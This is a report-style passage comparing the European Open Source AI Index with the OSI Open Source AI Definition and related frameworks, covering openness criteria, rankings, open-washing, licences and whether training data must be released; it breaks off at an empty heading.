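# The European Open Source AI Index compared with the OSI Open Source AI Definition, the Model Openness Framework and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

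## Openness as a matter of degree: how the European index scores a model

Developers call an AI system open source when they have made its parts public, but they disagree about which parts this must include. Some publish a model along with the data and code that produced it, while others publish only the finished model. Since 2023 several groups have built frameworks for judging claims of openness. The European Open Source AI Index, run by researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, grades each model on 14 criteria. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source software, published a pass-or-fail definition of open source AI in October 2024. The Linux Foundation, which hosts large open source projects, sorts models into three classes under its Model Openness Framework. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford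 University, scores companies on what they disclose.

### What there is to open

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Developers write training code, which runs an enormous quantity of text (the training data) through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The first large run produces a base model. Developers then train it further, typically on sample instructions with good answers and on human ratings of its replies. This instruction tuning produces the end model that users interact with. Papers, technical reports and summary sheets document the process in varying detail.

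The word "open" has a fairly settled meaning for ordinary software. In the post that launched the index, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) write that most people would agree that anyone can inspect, adjust and redistribute the source of an open source program. The source is the code that programmers wrote, and anyone who has it can see how the program works and rebuild it. It is less obvious what counts as the source of a language model. Some people say it is the training code, while others say the training data matter just as much, since the model would do nothing without them.

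Companies most often release a model's weights, which few people would call its source. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model, whatever else its developer withholds. With enough hardware, a person can use the weights to run the model privately or train it further, but they reveal almost nothing about which texts went into the model or what the developers filtered out. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, a 2026 paper, warns that weights alone do not ensure transparency, reproducibility or accountability. In Radboud University's *'Open-washing' generative AI*, Mark Dingemanse, one of the index's founders, gave the example of a company's claim that its model can pass the bar exam, which may or may not be impressive depending on what was in the training data.

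Open-washing means claiming credit for openness while withholding what outsiders need to inspect or rebuild a system. Companies have a marketing incentive to do this, and the EU AI Act adds a legal one by exempting open source models from some duties. In December 2025 the French company Mistral AI released the weights of Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion parameters, but not the training data. Liesenfeld (2025), writing on the index's news page, called this open-washing on the grounds that Mistral had conflated "open-weight" with "open-source". No one disputes that Mistral withheld the data, but the post quotes none of Mistral's marketing, so readers cannot check the charge from the post alone. Earlier, in August, Dingemanse (2025) had named Mistral among the companies that had retreated from "open source" to the more precise "open weights".

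### From a leaderboard to an index

The index grew out of Opening Up ChatGPT, a public table that the Radboud group launched in July 2023 to track the openness of instruction-tuned language models. It soon covered more than 50 models from over 25 providers.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) gave the fullest account of the method a year later in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, which surveyed 40 text generators and 6 text-to-image generators. They searched the web for systems whose makers advertised them as open, then graded each system on 14 dimensions, using only what the makers had published. OpenAI's ChatGPT and DALL-E served as closed reference points. Most image generators have no instruction-tuning step, so for image generators Liesenfeld and Dingemanse replaced two of the dimensions with watermarking and prompt moderation. They graded both on documentation, so a maker who stated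 plainly that a system had no watermark got full credit.

A few text generators came close to full openness, among them OLMo Instruct from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), BloomZ from the BigScience research collaboration, and LLM360's AmberChat. Roughly the bottom third offered little besides weights, and some of these were barely more open than ChatGPT. Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral, the big commercial developers in the survey, were all in the lower ranks. Among the image generators, only Stable Diffusion stood out as open.

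Dingemanse and Liesenfeld drew from this the idea behind the index, that openness is composite (it has several parts) and gradient (each part comes in degrees). They compare it to press freedom, which the World Press Freedom Index scores by combining separate measures of political, legal and sociocultural conditions.

The European Open Source AI Index is a non-profit resource. Andreas Liesenfeld, an assistant professor at Radboud University, and Dingemanse, an associate professor there, maintain it with a small team of academics and community members. They launched it in February 2025, partly because very large tables are hard to read, and added filters, guides and side-by-side comparisons. The index covers code, video and audio models as well as text and images. The university's Centre for Language Studies and the Dutch Research Council support it.

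The team behind the European Open Source AI Index aims to include any instruction-tuned generative system that the responsible organisation describes or markets as "open" or "open-source", according to the readme of the index's *main-database*. Some of these claims are very weak. Proton, a European company known for private email, released an assistant called Lumo in July 2025 and advertised its code as fully open source. Dingemanse found nothing open about it and gave it the worst result in the index's history. Proton replied that Lumo is not a model and merely uses open models, including OLMo. Dingemanse kept the grade because the only public code was for the mobile and web apps, and Proton had not disclosed how the service chooses which model answers a query. Dingemanse did acknowledge that Lumo may turn out to be too loose a collection of parts to belong in the index.

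### The fourteen criteria

The index sorts its criteria into three groups and grades each criterion as open, partial or closed. Its database links each grade to the evidence.

Availability covers five things: the data sources and weights of the base model, the data sources and weights of the end model, and the training code. The question for base model data is "Are datasources for training the base model comprehensively documented and made available?" A model earns the open grade if all its data sources are "open for inspection or shared", the partial grade if some are, and the closed grade if none are. The same test applies to the data used to train the end model further. Although the question seems to require developers to make the data available, a model can earn the open grade with sources that outsiders can only inspect, so the grade doesn't guarantee that anyone can download the data.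 In the 2024 survey, even the developers of the most open models only described their data instead of sharing it directly, sometimes because of licensing restrictions.

In 2024, a base model earned full marks for its weights only if its developer shared them and opened the training procedure to inspection. Now sharing the weights is enough. For training code, full marks require the source code for processing the data, training the model and tuning it.

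Documentation has six criteria:

- **Code documentation** for every step of data processing, training and tuning.
- **Hardware architecture**, meaning a description of the machines and the training set-up.
- **A preprint**, an archived paper that covers all major parts of the system.
- **A peer-reviewed paper** with the same coverage.
- **A model card**, a standardised summary of a model's design, training and evaluation.
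- **A datasheet**, the equivalent for a dataset, in the format that Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2021.

Access has three criteria: package, API and licence. A packaged release in a software repository earns full marks. An API, the interface through which other programs send queries to a model, earns full marks if its only restrictions are security measures, while a commercial API gets the partial grade. For full marks on licence, OSI-approved licences must cover the whole project, down to the training code and every source of data. A project gets the partial grade if an approved licence covers only some parts, such as the weights, and the closed grade if it has no approved licence or its terms are unclear.

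This is stricter than the 2024 version, which also gave full credit for a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), which permits reuse but forbids listed harmful uses. Read literally, the new test is very hard to pass, because the OSI reviews software licences, while dataset publishers commonly use Creative Commons licences, as the index does for its own data.

### From grades to a score

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse scored a system by adding up its grades across 14 equally weighted dimensions. An open grade was worth 1 point, a partial grade 0.5 and a closed grade 0, so the maximum score was 14. Under the 2024 criteria, a developer who released both sets of weights and nothing else would have scored 1.5, with 1 point for the end model and 0.5 for the base model because its training procedure stayed closed.

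It is unclear whether the live index still uses this rule. The database readme defines the grades, but neither it nor the list of models published on 27 August 2026 gives points or weights. The list's filter panel shows 12 criteria, without the package and API ones, although a guide on the same site still refers to 14 dimensions. The team may have dropped these two criteria from the score or only from the filters.

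### BloomZ and Llama 2 in 2024

The 2024 paper illustrated its method by comparing BloomZ with Llama 2, which Meta had announced as "the next generation of our open source large language model". The comparison is now dated because Meta has released several newer Llama models and the criteria have changed, but it shows what each row measures.

| Dimension (2024) | BloomZ | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Code for training, fine-tuning and running the model | Scripts for running the model only |
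| Base model data | Documented in great detail | Described only as a mix from publicly available sources |
| Base model weights | Available | Available after a consent form |
| Instruction-tuning data | A named and documented collection, xP3 | Over a million human comparisons, undisclosed |
| Instruction-tuned weights | Openly available | Available on request |
| Code documentation | Thorough and maintained | None, as the code is closed |
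| Architecture | Several scientific papers and a code repository | Less detail, scattered over websites and a preprint |
| Preprint | Several, detailed on data and fine-tuning | One, vague on both |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Several, including one on the carbon footprint | None known |
| Model card | Covers design and evaluation, with references on data | Minimal, with nothing on training data |
| Datasheet | Yes | No |
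| Package | None | None |
| API | Through a service called Petals | Behind a sign-up form |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 for code, RAIL for weights | Meta's own Community Licence |

The paper concluded that only BloomZ could substantially claim to be open source and that Llama 2 was "at best open weights". The two models differ most in the rows about data. They look most alike in having weights that people can obtain and licences that restrict harmful use, though there are smaller differences here too. For instance, BloomZ's RAIL licence obliges users to state that a text is machine-generated, whereas Meta's licence only forbids them to present it as human work.

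BloomZ was not fully open either. It had no package, and Dingemanse (2024) noted, in a guide based on the same comparison, that neither model was fully under an OSI-approved licence. Under the current licence test, BloomZ can earn at most a partial grade.

### The ranking of August 2026

The European Open Source AI Index published a list of 123 entries on 27 August 2026. YuLan, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in China, is first. Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, is second, BLOOMZ is third and OLMo is fourth. Llama 4 is 86th, Mistral Large 3 is 96th, Llama 2 is 103rd and Lumo is last.

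The European Open Source AI Index ranks models by openness. In July 2025, its home page introduced an earlier version of the list as models "ranked by openness", and Lumo's place at the bottom of the current list fits Dingemanse's verdict. The ranking does not consider capability, so a model from 2023 can hold third place. Kalra (2025) introduced a separate label for capability, with three performance classes called Latest, Full and Limited.

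The evidence notes in the September 2025 version of the European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 4* entry explain most of the model's position. Meta named broad categories of base training data, including public Instagram and Facebook posts, but disclosed nothing about the fine-tuning data beyond an assurance of quality. Anyone who wants the weights must accept Meta's licence and provide a large amount of personal information. The index team found code for running the model but none for training it, and no preprint, peer-reviewed paper or datasheet. It did find an adequate model card and a packaged release.

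A model's exact position in the index deserves little trust, because many models must have tied scores. Under the 2024 rule, fourteen criteria with three grades each allow only 29 different totals, and the index lists 123 models. Positions 90 to 101 look like a tie, because the twelve models run in reverse alphabetical order, from XVERSE to BitNet, as they would if the website sorted equal scores by name. Mistral Large 3 is in the middle of that run, so its distance from its immediate neighbours may mean nothing, although its distance from OLMo still means a great deal.

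### Where judgement enters

Grading a model takes judgment, for example about whether a preprint covers "all major parts" of a system or only some of them. Under the procedure described in the 2024 paper, anyone may propose a grade with evidence, and a domain expert reviews it before publication. Individual grades are easy to contest because each one links to its evidence, but few outsiders seem to take part. The catalogue record of the European Open Source AI Index's database lists proposed edits from three accounts, all belonging to members of the team. The 2024 paper also describes the work on training data as "only scraping the surface", since the size of the datasets and the complexity of some training procedures make it hard to establish what a developer used and how.

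A second weakness is the unit of assessment. The team's guideline is to list each model family once, under its newest version, and to grade the largest model in it. The team acknowledges in the readme that this can miss differences between sizes and does not show how a family changes over time. It followed the guideline for OLMo, where version 3 replaced version 2 and the earlier result is no longer in the list. But Meta's Llama has five separate entries, from Llama 2 to Llama 4.

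The index gives every criterion equal weight, so a peer-reviewed paper counts as much as the base model's training data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse say they chose this for simplicity and transparency, and write that "different choices are possible", such as counting data or instruction tuning more heavily where those matter most. People who work with models do not seem to value all criteria equally. Kalra and Dingemanse (2025) describe a survey of music-technology researchers, part of a project that adapted the framework to music generators, in which respondents considered open code, model weights and documentation more essential than other attributes.

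According to the 2024 paper, a regulator could divide the scale into bands like those on EU energy labels, or reduce the score to a single open-or-closed verdict, which the paper describes as a gross oversimplification. The paper also predicts that companies will lobby for a formula that gives the most weight to the criteria that are easiest to satisfy.

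## Open source as a threshold: the OSI definition and where its verdicts differ from the index

Version 1.0 of the OSI's Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), released on 28 October 2024, gives the kind of yes-or-no verdict that Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had warned against a few months earlier.

### What the definition requires

The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) starts from four freedoms borrowed from the free software movement. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes.

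The OSI's older definition for software requires source code in the "preferred form" for making modifications, because permission to modify something is little use without the right materials. According to the OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody clearly knew what the preferred form of an AI system was when the project began. The OSAID settles on three elements, and a developer must supply all of them.

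| Element | What the developer must provide | Legal terms |
|---|---|---|
| Data information | Enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system | OSI-approved terms |
| Code | The complete source code used to process the data and to train and run the system | OSI-approved licences |
| Parameters | The weights and other settings | OSI-approved terms |

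Data information is a description of the data, and developers may withhold data they cannot share. This is the most disputed part of the definition.

The table lists "licences" for code and "terms" for parameters because nobody yet knows whether copyright covers a model's weights. If it doesn't, people may not need a licence to use them. The OSI still wants an explicit statement that the weights are free for everyone, and it will approve only terms that secure all four freedoms. Developers can still require anyone who modifies the system to release the new version under the same terms.

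The OSI's requirements are the same whether a developer advertises a system, a model or just weights. A company that offers "open source weights" must also supply the code and data information behind them, so a model released only as weights does not qualify. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) notes that most models released under popular software licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT are only open-weight models by the OSI's standard.

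### How the OSI drafted it

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) began its research in 2022 and started public drafting in late 2023. It had planned to finish in 2025, but partners worried that EU regulators would write their own definition first. The OSI says its board therefore set a deadline of October 2024. The board also required the definition to come with real examples of systems that pass.

In early 2024, volunteers in four groups studied Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia and OpenCV (a computer vision library). Using a list from the Linux Foundation's framework, they voted on which components people need to exercise the four freedoms. Training code and model parameters came out as "required", training datasets and research papers as "maybe required", and model cards as "likely not required". The OSI set the cutoff just above "maybe required" so that it would have a draft to test on actual systems,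 and acknowledged that this choice was arbitrary.

More than 50 volunteers from nearly 30 countries took part. Critics objected that the selection of volunteers was biased and that voting was the wrong method. Some companies complained that they had no time to agree on an official position. Endorsers at launch included the Mozilla Foundation, Bloomberg, the Linux company SUSE, and the model developers EleutherAI and LLM360. In the Open Source Initiative's release announcement (2024), Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla conceded that the position on training data "may not be a perfect place to be", but warned that a purer standard that no developer met could backfire.

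The OSI does not certify AI systems. It reviews legal documents, as it does for software, and leaves others to apply the definition. It adopted this policy partly because most of the volunteers who tried to check 13 systems in the spring of 2024 could not find enough public documentation to finish. The OSAID is a pass-or-fail test, but a company can announce that its model meets it and the OSI will not rule on the claim. The European index, by contrast, publishes a result for every model it lists.

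### A gate or a scale

In a forum thread called *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, Dingemanse argued to the OSI against a yes-or-no definition. His argument, which Liesenfeld and Dingemanse develop at greater length, begins with the EU AI Act, which rewards models that count as open source and so makes companies want the label. If the label depends on the licence alone, the licence and its definition form "a single pressure point" for corporate lobbying.

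Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also argue that companies tend to capture a standard by weakening it. Their example is fair-trade coffee, which began as a grassroots effort to get farmers and labourers better terms. Within a decade, they write, multinationals such as Starbucks and Nestlé had adopted the label and turned it into a marketing tool, and sociologists found that the companies did so mainly by diluting the standards. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse conclude that assessors should grade openness on many criteria, so that no single concession gives a company the full benefit of being called open.

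Part of this argument does not apply to version 1.0 of the OSAID. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, writing before its release, asked what would stop a company from putting its weights under an approved licence and collecting the benefits of open source. The requirements for code and data information now prevent that. But lobbyists can still try to influence how phrases such as "sufficiently detailed" and "skilled person" are interpreted, especially when no one is responsible for ruling on their meaning.

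The coffee example supports the claim that companies dilute standards, but it doesn't show whether a graded standard would have held up better. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse acknowledge that "metrics can be gamed", and describe their own chart of ways to turn grades into scores as "both a manual for lobbyists and the means to counter them".

The OSI replied at a conference in Amsterdam in 2025. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), its executive director, Stefano Maffulli, described open source as a gate with minimum conditions. He pointed out that the operating systems Linux and BSD both qualify, although their licences are quite different. Jordan Maris, the OSI's EU policy analyst, added that lawmakers need a clear definition because several governments are writing special provisions for open source into their AI laws. Negotiators of the EU AI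 Act had struggled without one.

Maris has a point, because a developer either gets a legal exemption or doesn't. Buyers face a similar choice. The Ontario Council of University Libraries endorsed the OSAID while evaluating AI systems for adoption, and in its statement in the Open Source Initiative's *Endorser organizations* it praised the baseline requirements as useful for that purpose. A regulator or library that used the index would also have to choose a cut-off, such as 10 points out of 14, and companies would lobby over that number.

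A total score also lets a model's strengths make up for its gaps. Under the index's 2024 scoring rule, a model with closed grades on both training data criteria and open grades on everything else would get 12 points out of 14. Under the OSAID, a model fails if its developer withholds all information about the training data, however open the rest is. But a pass-or-fail verdict doesn't show how close a model came to passing. BLOOM, which lacks only suitable licence terms, gets the same formal verdict as a model whose developer has released nothing but weights.

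In *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, lawyers writing for Wolters Kluwer call the OSAID a "take it or leave it" approach. They expect it to help curb industry capture of the term "open source", but they worry that few projects will comply and would prefer several tiers of openness. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) concludes from interviews with experts that openness cannot be binary, although the experts did not put it in those words. The OSI's threshold can still be compatible with degrees of openness, if "open source" means everything above a certain degree. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) observes that software, too, has nuances of openness beyond the OSI's binary definition, and the OSI accepts that other organisations may add requirements to its baseline.

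Users of these models also disagree about the name. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts from r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run models on their own hardware. It found "purists" who want strict criteria and "pragmatists" who value any release they can use, even if it includes only the weights. The OSAID would satisfy some of the purists. The pragmatists care about things neither framework focuses on, such as whether a model is reliable and runs on the hardware they have.

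### Comparing the verdicts

The table compares the verdicts from the volunteers' 2024 review with the same models' positions in the European Open Source AI Index of August 2026, which has 123 entries.

| Model | Volunteers' verdict, 2024 | Index position, 2026 | Is it the same model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Would pass with other licence terms | 3rd | Same base model; the index grades BLOOMZ, built on it |
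| OLMo | Pass | 4th | No, the index lists OLMo 3 |
| Amber | Pass | 7th | Same base model |
| Pythia | Pass | 8th | Same base model family |
| T5 | Pass | 21st | Partly, the index merges several releases |
| Falcon | Would probably pass with other licence terms | 84th | No, the index lists Falcon-H1 |
| Llama 2 | Fail | 103rd | Yes |
| CrystalCoder | Pass | 111th | Same base model; the index grades CrystalChat, built on it |
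| Grok | Fail | 122nd | No, the index lists Grok 2 |

The OSI says, with good reason, that these results are not certifications. The volunteers worked from drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8, which were looser than version 1.0. Draft 0.0.8 listed details such as the provenance of datasets and the methods for cleaning them as examples of what data information would include. Version 1.0 requires a complete description of the data and adds lists of where to get it. A system that passed in 2024 might therefore fail now.

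The exercise tested the draft definition as much as the models. The OSI already had a view of which models should qualify, and it wanted to know whether a definition that did not require training datasets would include Pythia and still exclude Grok, Phi and Llama.

For most of the models that passed, the two frameworks roughly agree. They differ most on CrystalCoder, apparently because of a mistake in the index. As of April 2026, the European Open Source AI Index's *Crystal* entry gave "Llama2" as the source of both the base model's training data and its weights. But in *Crystal*, Tao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe training the model themselves. They first used 345 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from SlimPajama, a dataset of mostly ordinary text, and then another 927 billion tokens, 63% of them computer code from a collection called the Stack. The model's design borrows from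 Llama, among other models, which may explain the confusion.

Tao and colleagues also released their datasets, their processing and training code, and more than 130 intermediate versions of the model. The index entry had nothing under training code, hardware or preprint, although their paper reports 37 days of training on 16 Cerebras machines. *LLM360* (2023) had already announced the release of CrystalCoder's training code and data sequence. Amber came from the same organisation in the same release and is 7th in the index, so a corrected entry would probably move Crystal up by dozens of places. The published materials support the OSI's pass better than its review does, because the only reviewer of the LLM360 models worked for LLM360 and so wasn't independent.

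T5, a text model that Google released in 2019, is a milder case, because it still ranks 21st out of 123, within the top fifth. The European Open Source AI Index's *T5* entry links to evidence on data, weights, code and a peer-reviewed paper. It has no evidence of a packaged release or an API, but the OSAID requires neither. The entry also describes the licensing of the base model's data as unclear. This uncertainty counts against T5 in the index, whose licence criterion also covers data sources. It need not matter under the OSAID, which requires approved terms for the information about the data but not for the data itself.

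These differences may not account for the whole gap. The index entry combines the original T5 with two later releases, T5X and FLAN-T5, so it is hard to tell which one a given grade applies to. The OSI's verdict is also uncertain because it rests on a single volunteer. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* contradicts it, naming T5 and OLMo 2 as models that would not meet the OSAID. The volunteers' review included T5 but predated OLMo 2.

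The index and the OSI definition disagree more sharply over Fietje, which ranks 18th, three places above T5. Fietje is a Dutch model that Bram Vanroy built on Microsoft's Phi-2. Phi-2 failed the OSI exercise because it lacked required components, and Tao and colleagues note that the synthetic datasets behind the Phi models are not public. Since the OSAID requires data information for everything that went into a set of weights, Vanroy could not make Fietje compliant without Microsoft's help. In the index, a developer like Vanroy can still earn full marks for the later training and its documentation, and loses points mainly on the criteria for the base model.

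### BLOOM and restrictions on use

BLOOM's developers published nearly everything the OSAID requires, but the weights are under a RAIL, which forbids a list of uses. The index grades BLOOMZ and the OSI's volunteers looked at BLOOM, but a RAIL covers the weights of both. In the index, the licence is one of 14 criteria and can lower a model's score by at most one point under the 2024 rule. Under the OSAID, a RAIL alone makes a system fail, because the first freedom is to use the system "for any purpose".

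BigScience chose a RAIL for BLOOM instead of the unrestricted Apache 2.0 licence because it wanted to promote responsible use along with open access. People then kept asking whether BLOOM was open. *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a post introducing a successor licence, says it is because users may redistribute the model and publish modified versions. The drafters put "Open" in the successor's name to make this clearer.

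Dingemanse sided with BigScience in the *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* thread. He proposed that BLOOMZ's licence should count towards openness, or at least "should not necessarily detract from it". Liesenfeld and Dingemanse describe such licences as an extra layer of safety and accountability. Researchers can also inspect BLOOM's weights, code and data documentation under its RAIL as thoroughly as they could under Apache 2.0.

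The OSI treats responsible use as a separate matter, to be handled through means such as government regulation. Maris argues in the Open Source Initiative's 2025 report that restrictions on use also undercut the reason for legal exemptions, which is that anyone can build on open source AI. Allowing some restrictions also raises a practical problem, because someone has to decide which ones are acceptable. Wolters Kluwer's lawyers mention Google's Gemma 2, whose terms prohibit sexually explicit uses and the unlicensed practice of a profession, and Llama 2, whose licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A rule could allow limits meant to prevent harm and reject limits meant to hinder competitors, but assessors would have to judge the purpose of each clause. They would also have to consider whether the clauses work. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI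 Model Behavioral Use* favours such licences but argues that developers lack the tools to track whether users comply.

The European Open Source AI Index is now closer to the OSI's position on this point, since the licence criterion in its database no longer gives a RAIL full marks. According to the index's *BLOOMZ* entry, the licence "imposes some limitations". Yet Dingemanse, in his guide for the index, calls BLOOMZ's claim to be open source "well-founded". The OSI would not accept that claim until the licence changed.

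## Whether training data must be released

"Open data" can mean that a developer must publish the training data, say where others can get it, or only describe it. Someone with a copy can search the data and train on it immediately. Someone with a list of sources has to collect the data again, and some of it may no longer be available. Someone with only a description has to find or create similar data.

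### What the OSI asks of developers

In the FAQ to its definition, the Open Source Initiative sorts training data into four classes by legal status. The requirements it gives there differ slightly from those in the definition.

| Class | What it covers | Duty in the FAQ | Duty in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, modify and reshare | Share it | Describe it, and list where to get it if it is publicly available |
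| Public | Data that others can inspect while it stays available | Say in full where to get it | Describe it and list where to get it |
| Obtainable | Data that others can get, possibly for a fee | Say in full where to get it | Describe it and list where to get it |
| Unshareable | Data that the developer cannot share for explainable reasons, such as personal information | Describe it in detail | Describe it in detail |

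The duty to share open data appears only in the FAQ. No clause in version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) definition obliges a developer to release a dataset. In *The Open Source AI Definition RC1 is available for comments*, which announced a near-final draft, the OSI admitted that it had failed to make clear that "if you can share the data you must". It promised to look for better wording, but the next draft, *The Open Source AI Definition* 1.0-RC2, has the same data clause as the final version.

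Since then, the OSI has described the definition as if it required the release of training data. In slides from its *2025 affiliates town hall* (2025), it asks for the actual training dataset "when legally possible".

Suppose a company pays people to write 100,000 sample conversations, owns all the rights and keeps the conversations private. Because they aren't publicly available and no third party sells them, the definition requires the company only to describe them. Under the FAQ, though, the company should share them because it legally can. The company could still fail to meet the definition if no description would let a skilled person build a substantially equivalent system, but the OSI doesn't rule on such questions.

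### The case for requiring release

The main argument for release is that training data shapes a model as source code shapes a program. Luca Antiga, chief technology officer of the software company Lightning AI, made this argument in BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024). If the data is at least a significant part of the source, he said, the OSI has defined "an open source AI whose source is not open". Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) accepts that data and source code don't correspond exactly, but argues that "open source AI" is an analogy anyway and that the datasets are the part of a model most like a source.

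The OSI replies in its FAQ that nobody programs a model through its data in the usual sense. People write the Linux kernel's code and can reliably rebuild the kernel from it, whereas even a model's creators struggle to repeat a training run. This difference is real, but it is awkward for the OSI to rely on it, because the OSI's announcement of the near-final draft denies that open source has ever aimed at reproducible software.

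Supporters of release also say that people need the data to rebuild a model. In the forum thread *The Open Source AI Definition v.1.0-RC1 is available for comments*, a critic reported asking 15 practitioners in what form they would prefer to modify a model, and 87% chose the training data over the weights. The poll was tiny and the critic had a declared position, so it shows little more than that practitioners disagree with the OSI's volunteers, who had rated training code above training datasets.

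The OSI had suggested that developers could remove non-public data from a training set and retrain on the rest. A reply in another thread, *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI* (2024), makes the better point that nobody can remove data from a dataset they don't have. This is only partly right, because a developer with a list of the public sources can collect those and leave out the private part. But someone who wants to delete a few thousand mislabelled records from a withheld dataset can't, and would have to replace the whole dataset.

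The stronger argument for releasing training data is that auditors need it. The OSI concedes that training data is important for studying a model, and the freedom to study is one of the four freedoms in its definition. A description of the data contains only what the developer noticed and chose to report. To check whether the questions from a bar exam were in the training data, for example, an auditor has to search the data itself. The OSI answers that a detailed description lets users understand a system's biases, but it can do so only for biases that show up in the description.

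The last premise is that a vague requirement invites open-washing. In the thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, Dingemanse wrote that openness lags most in datasets, and that a definition that is vague about them "risks being toothless and vulnerable to open-washing". He was commenting during the drafting process, and the more detailed data clause in version 1.0 answers part of his complaint.

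Other critics have more practical reasons. Antiga worries that businesses won't get the legal assurance they are used to from software under the Apache 2.0 licence. Publishing the data probably wouldn't provide this, since publication can infringe copyright. According to Open Future, some open data advocates hope that requiring data release would push developers to share more. That depends on whether developers are withholding much data they could legally release.

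Bruce Perens and Amanda Brock, two of the best-known critics of the OSI's AI definition, gave FOSS Force different objections about a year after its release. Perens, who co-founded the OSI and wrote its original definition of open source, thinks the main problem is that AI systems that remember conversations turn their users into contributors, many of whom would rather keep those conversations private. He also said that open-washing has continued and that most AI vendors don't accept the OSI's authority. Brock, who runs the industry body OpenUK and is a former OSI board member, thinks the new definition was unnecessary and has undermined the old one. She would define openness separately for software, data, models and weights, because each has its own rights and licences. Requiring developers to publish their data would not resolve either objection.

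### The case for letting developers withhold data

The OSI first argues that people modify models without the original data, as Vanroy did when he built Fietje on Phi-2. But if further training were all that people needed, weights would be enough, and the OSI would have no reason to demand training code or data information. It demands them because it also wants others to be able to build a changed system from scratch, which requires either the data or a good substitute.

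The legal argument against requiring release is harder to answer. Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament who was director of developer policy at GitHub, sets it out in *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information*. The EU, Japan and Singapore have copyright exceptions that let developers copy protected works for text and data mining, including AI training. The EU's exceptions don't let them republish those works. If the definition of open source AI required developers to publish their training data, they couldn't use the exceptions, while developers of proprietary models could.

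Reda doesn't think public domain data solves this. Works by US government employees are in the public domain in the US but not elsewhere. The first version of Mickey Mouse is free to use in the US but remains protected in Germany because of an 1892 treaty. A developer who copies a work for training has to follow the law of the country where the copying happens, but one who posts a dataset online has to follow the law of every country where people can download it.

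The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* discusses the Pile, the dataset behind the Pythia models, which went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement. The dataset appeared to be legal to share in Japan, but its status in the EU was unclear. The OSI asks whether a model would then be open source only in Japan, and whether it would lose that status when a dataset disappears. It also mentions federated learning, in which separate machines train on their own data without pooling it, so there is no central dataset to publish.

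There are two good replies. The first is that even if a strict definition excluded these models from "open source", their developers could still release them as open-weight models with documented data. Open Future would have preferred this, with "open source" reserved for systems that include open data. The second, from the *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI* thread, is that developers needn't distribute the data themselves, as long as the public can get it on the same terms as they did. That would allow a great deal of web text and exclude private collections.

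The OSI also argues that a strict rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. Open Future agreed in 2024 that open resources were too small and too uniform for training large models. The supply has grown since. According to EOLE's *Open source in the AI age* (2026), the French company Pleias released Common Corpus 2.5 in February 2026 with about 2.27 trillion tokens, which it describes as public domain or permissively licensed. By comparison, CrystalCoder was trained on about 1.27 trillion tokens. A developer could therefore train a useful model on open data, but participants in EOLE's workshop still didn't regard the fully open models as frontier models.

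The size of the niche also depends on how strictly one defines open data. In 2025, the Open Source Initiative praised Ai2 for training OLMo entirely on open datasets. A year earlier, it had written that Dolma, the dataset behind OLMo, seemed to have the same legal uncertainties as the Pile. Interconnects' *On the current definition of open-source AI* likewise reported that only some of Dolma was clear of copyright and privacy questions. If developers had to prove the legal status of every document, very few datasets of this size would qualify as open.

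*Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026) lists data sharing and uncertainty about the text and data mining exceptions among the main challenges for such projects. Open Future reports that the study draws on eight interviews with people from European initiatives, including OpenEuroLLM and GPT-NL.

### Patient records and web pages

A hospital might train a diagnostic model on the records of patients who agreed to this use but not to publication. A rule requiring release of the training data would prevent the model from being open source, even if the hospital published everything else. The "same terms" rule would too, because the public can't get the records. Under the OSAID, the model can qualify if the hospital describes the records well enough for another hospital to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients'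 records.

The OSI's rule works well here for modification, because the second hospital probably wants a model that suits its own patients anyway. The rule works less well for auditing. If the first hospital mislabelled scans from one ward, a description of the data is unlikely to reveal it, and a second model trained on different patients might not have the same fault. Those who want release can fairly say that outsiders can't fully study this model. But publishing the records would be worse than calling the model open source despite that limitation.

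Scraped web text is a less clear case. Reda gives the example of a model trained on public web text whose copyright holders have not opted out of text and data mining. The developer can't republish the text, but can say which version it used, when and how it retrieved each page, and how it split the text into tokens. A skilled person can then lawfully collect the same text.

Reda assumes that the text is version-controlled, which removes most of the difficulty. Ordinary web pages change and disappear. The OSI acknowledges that public data can degrade in this way and wants the description to serve as a fallback. Owners may also later opt out of the EU's general mining exception, so a commercial developer rebuilding the dataset after two years may not be allowed to copy pages that the original developer copied lawfully. A list of sources is therefore nearly as good as the data at first but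 becomes less useful over time. This is a good reason to publish as much of a web dataset as the law allows, a duty that the OSI left out of its definition.

### What the index does with data

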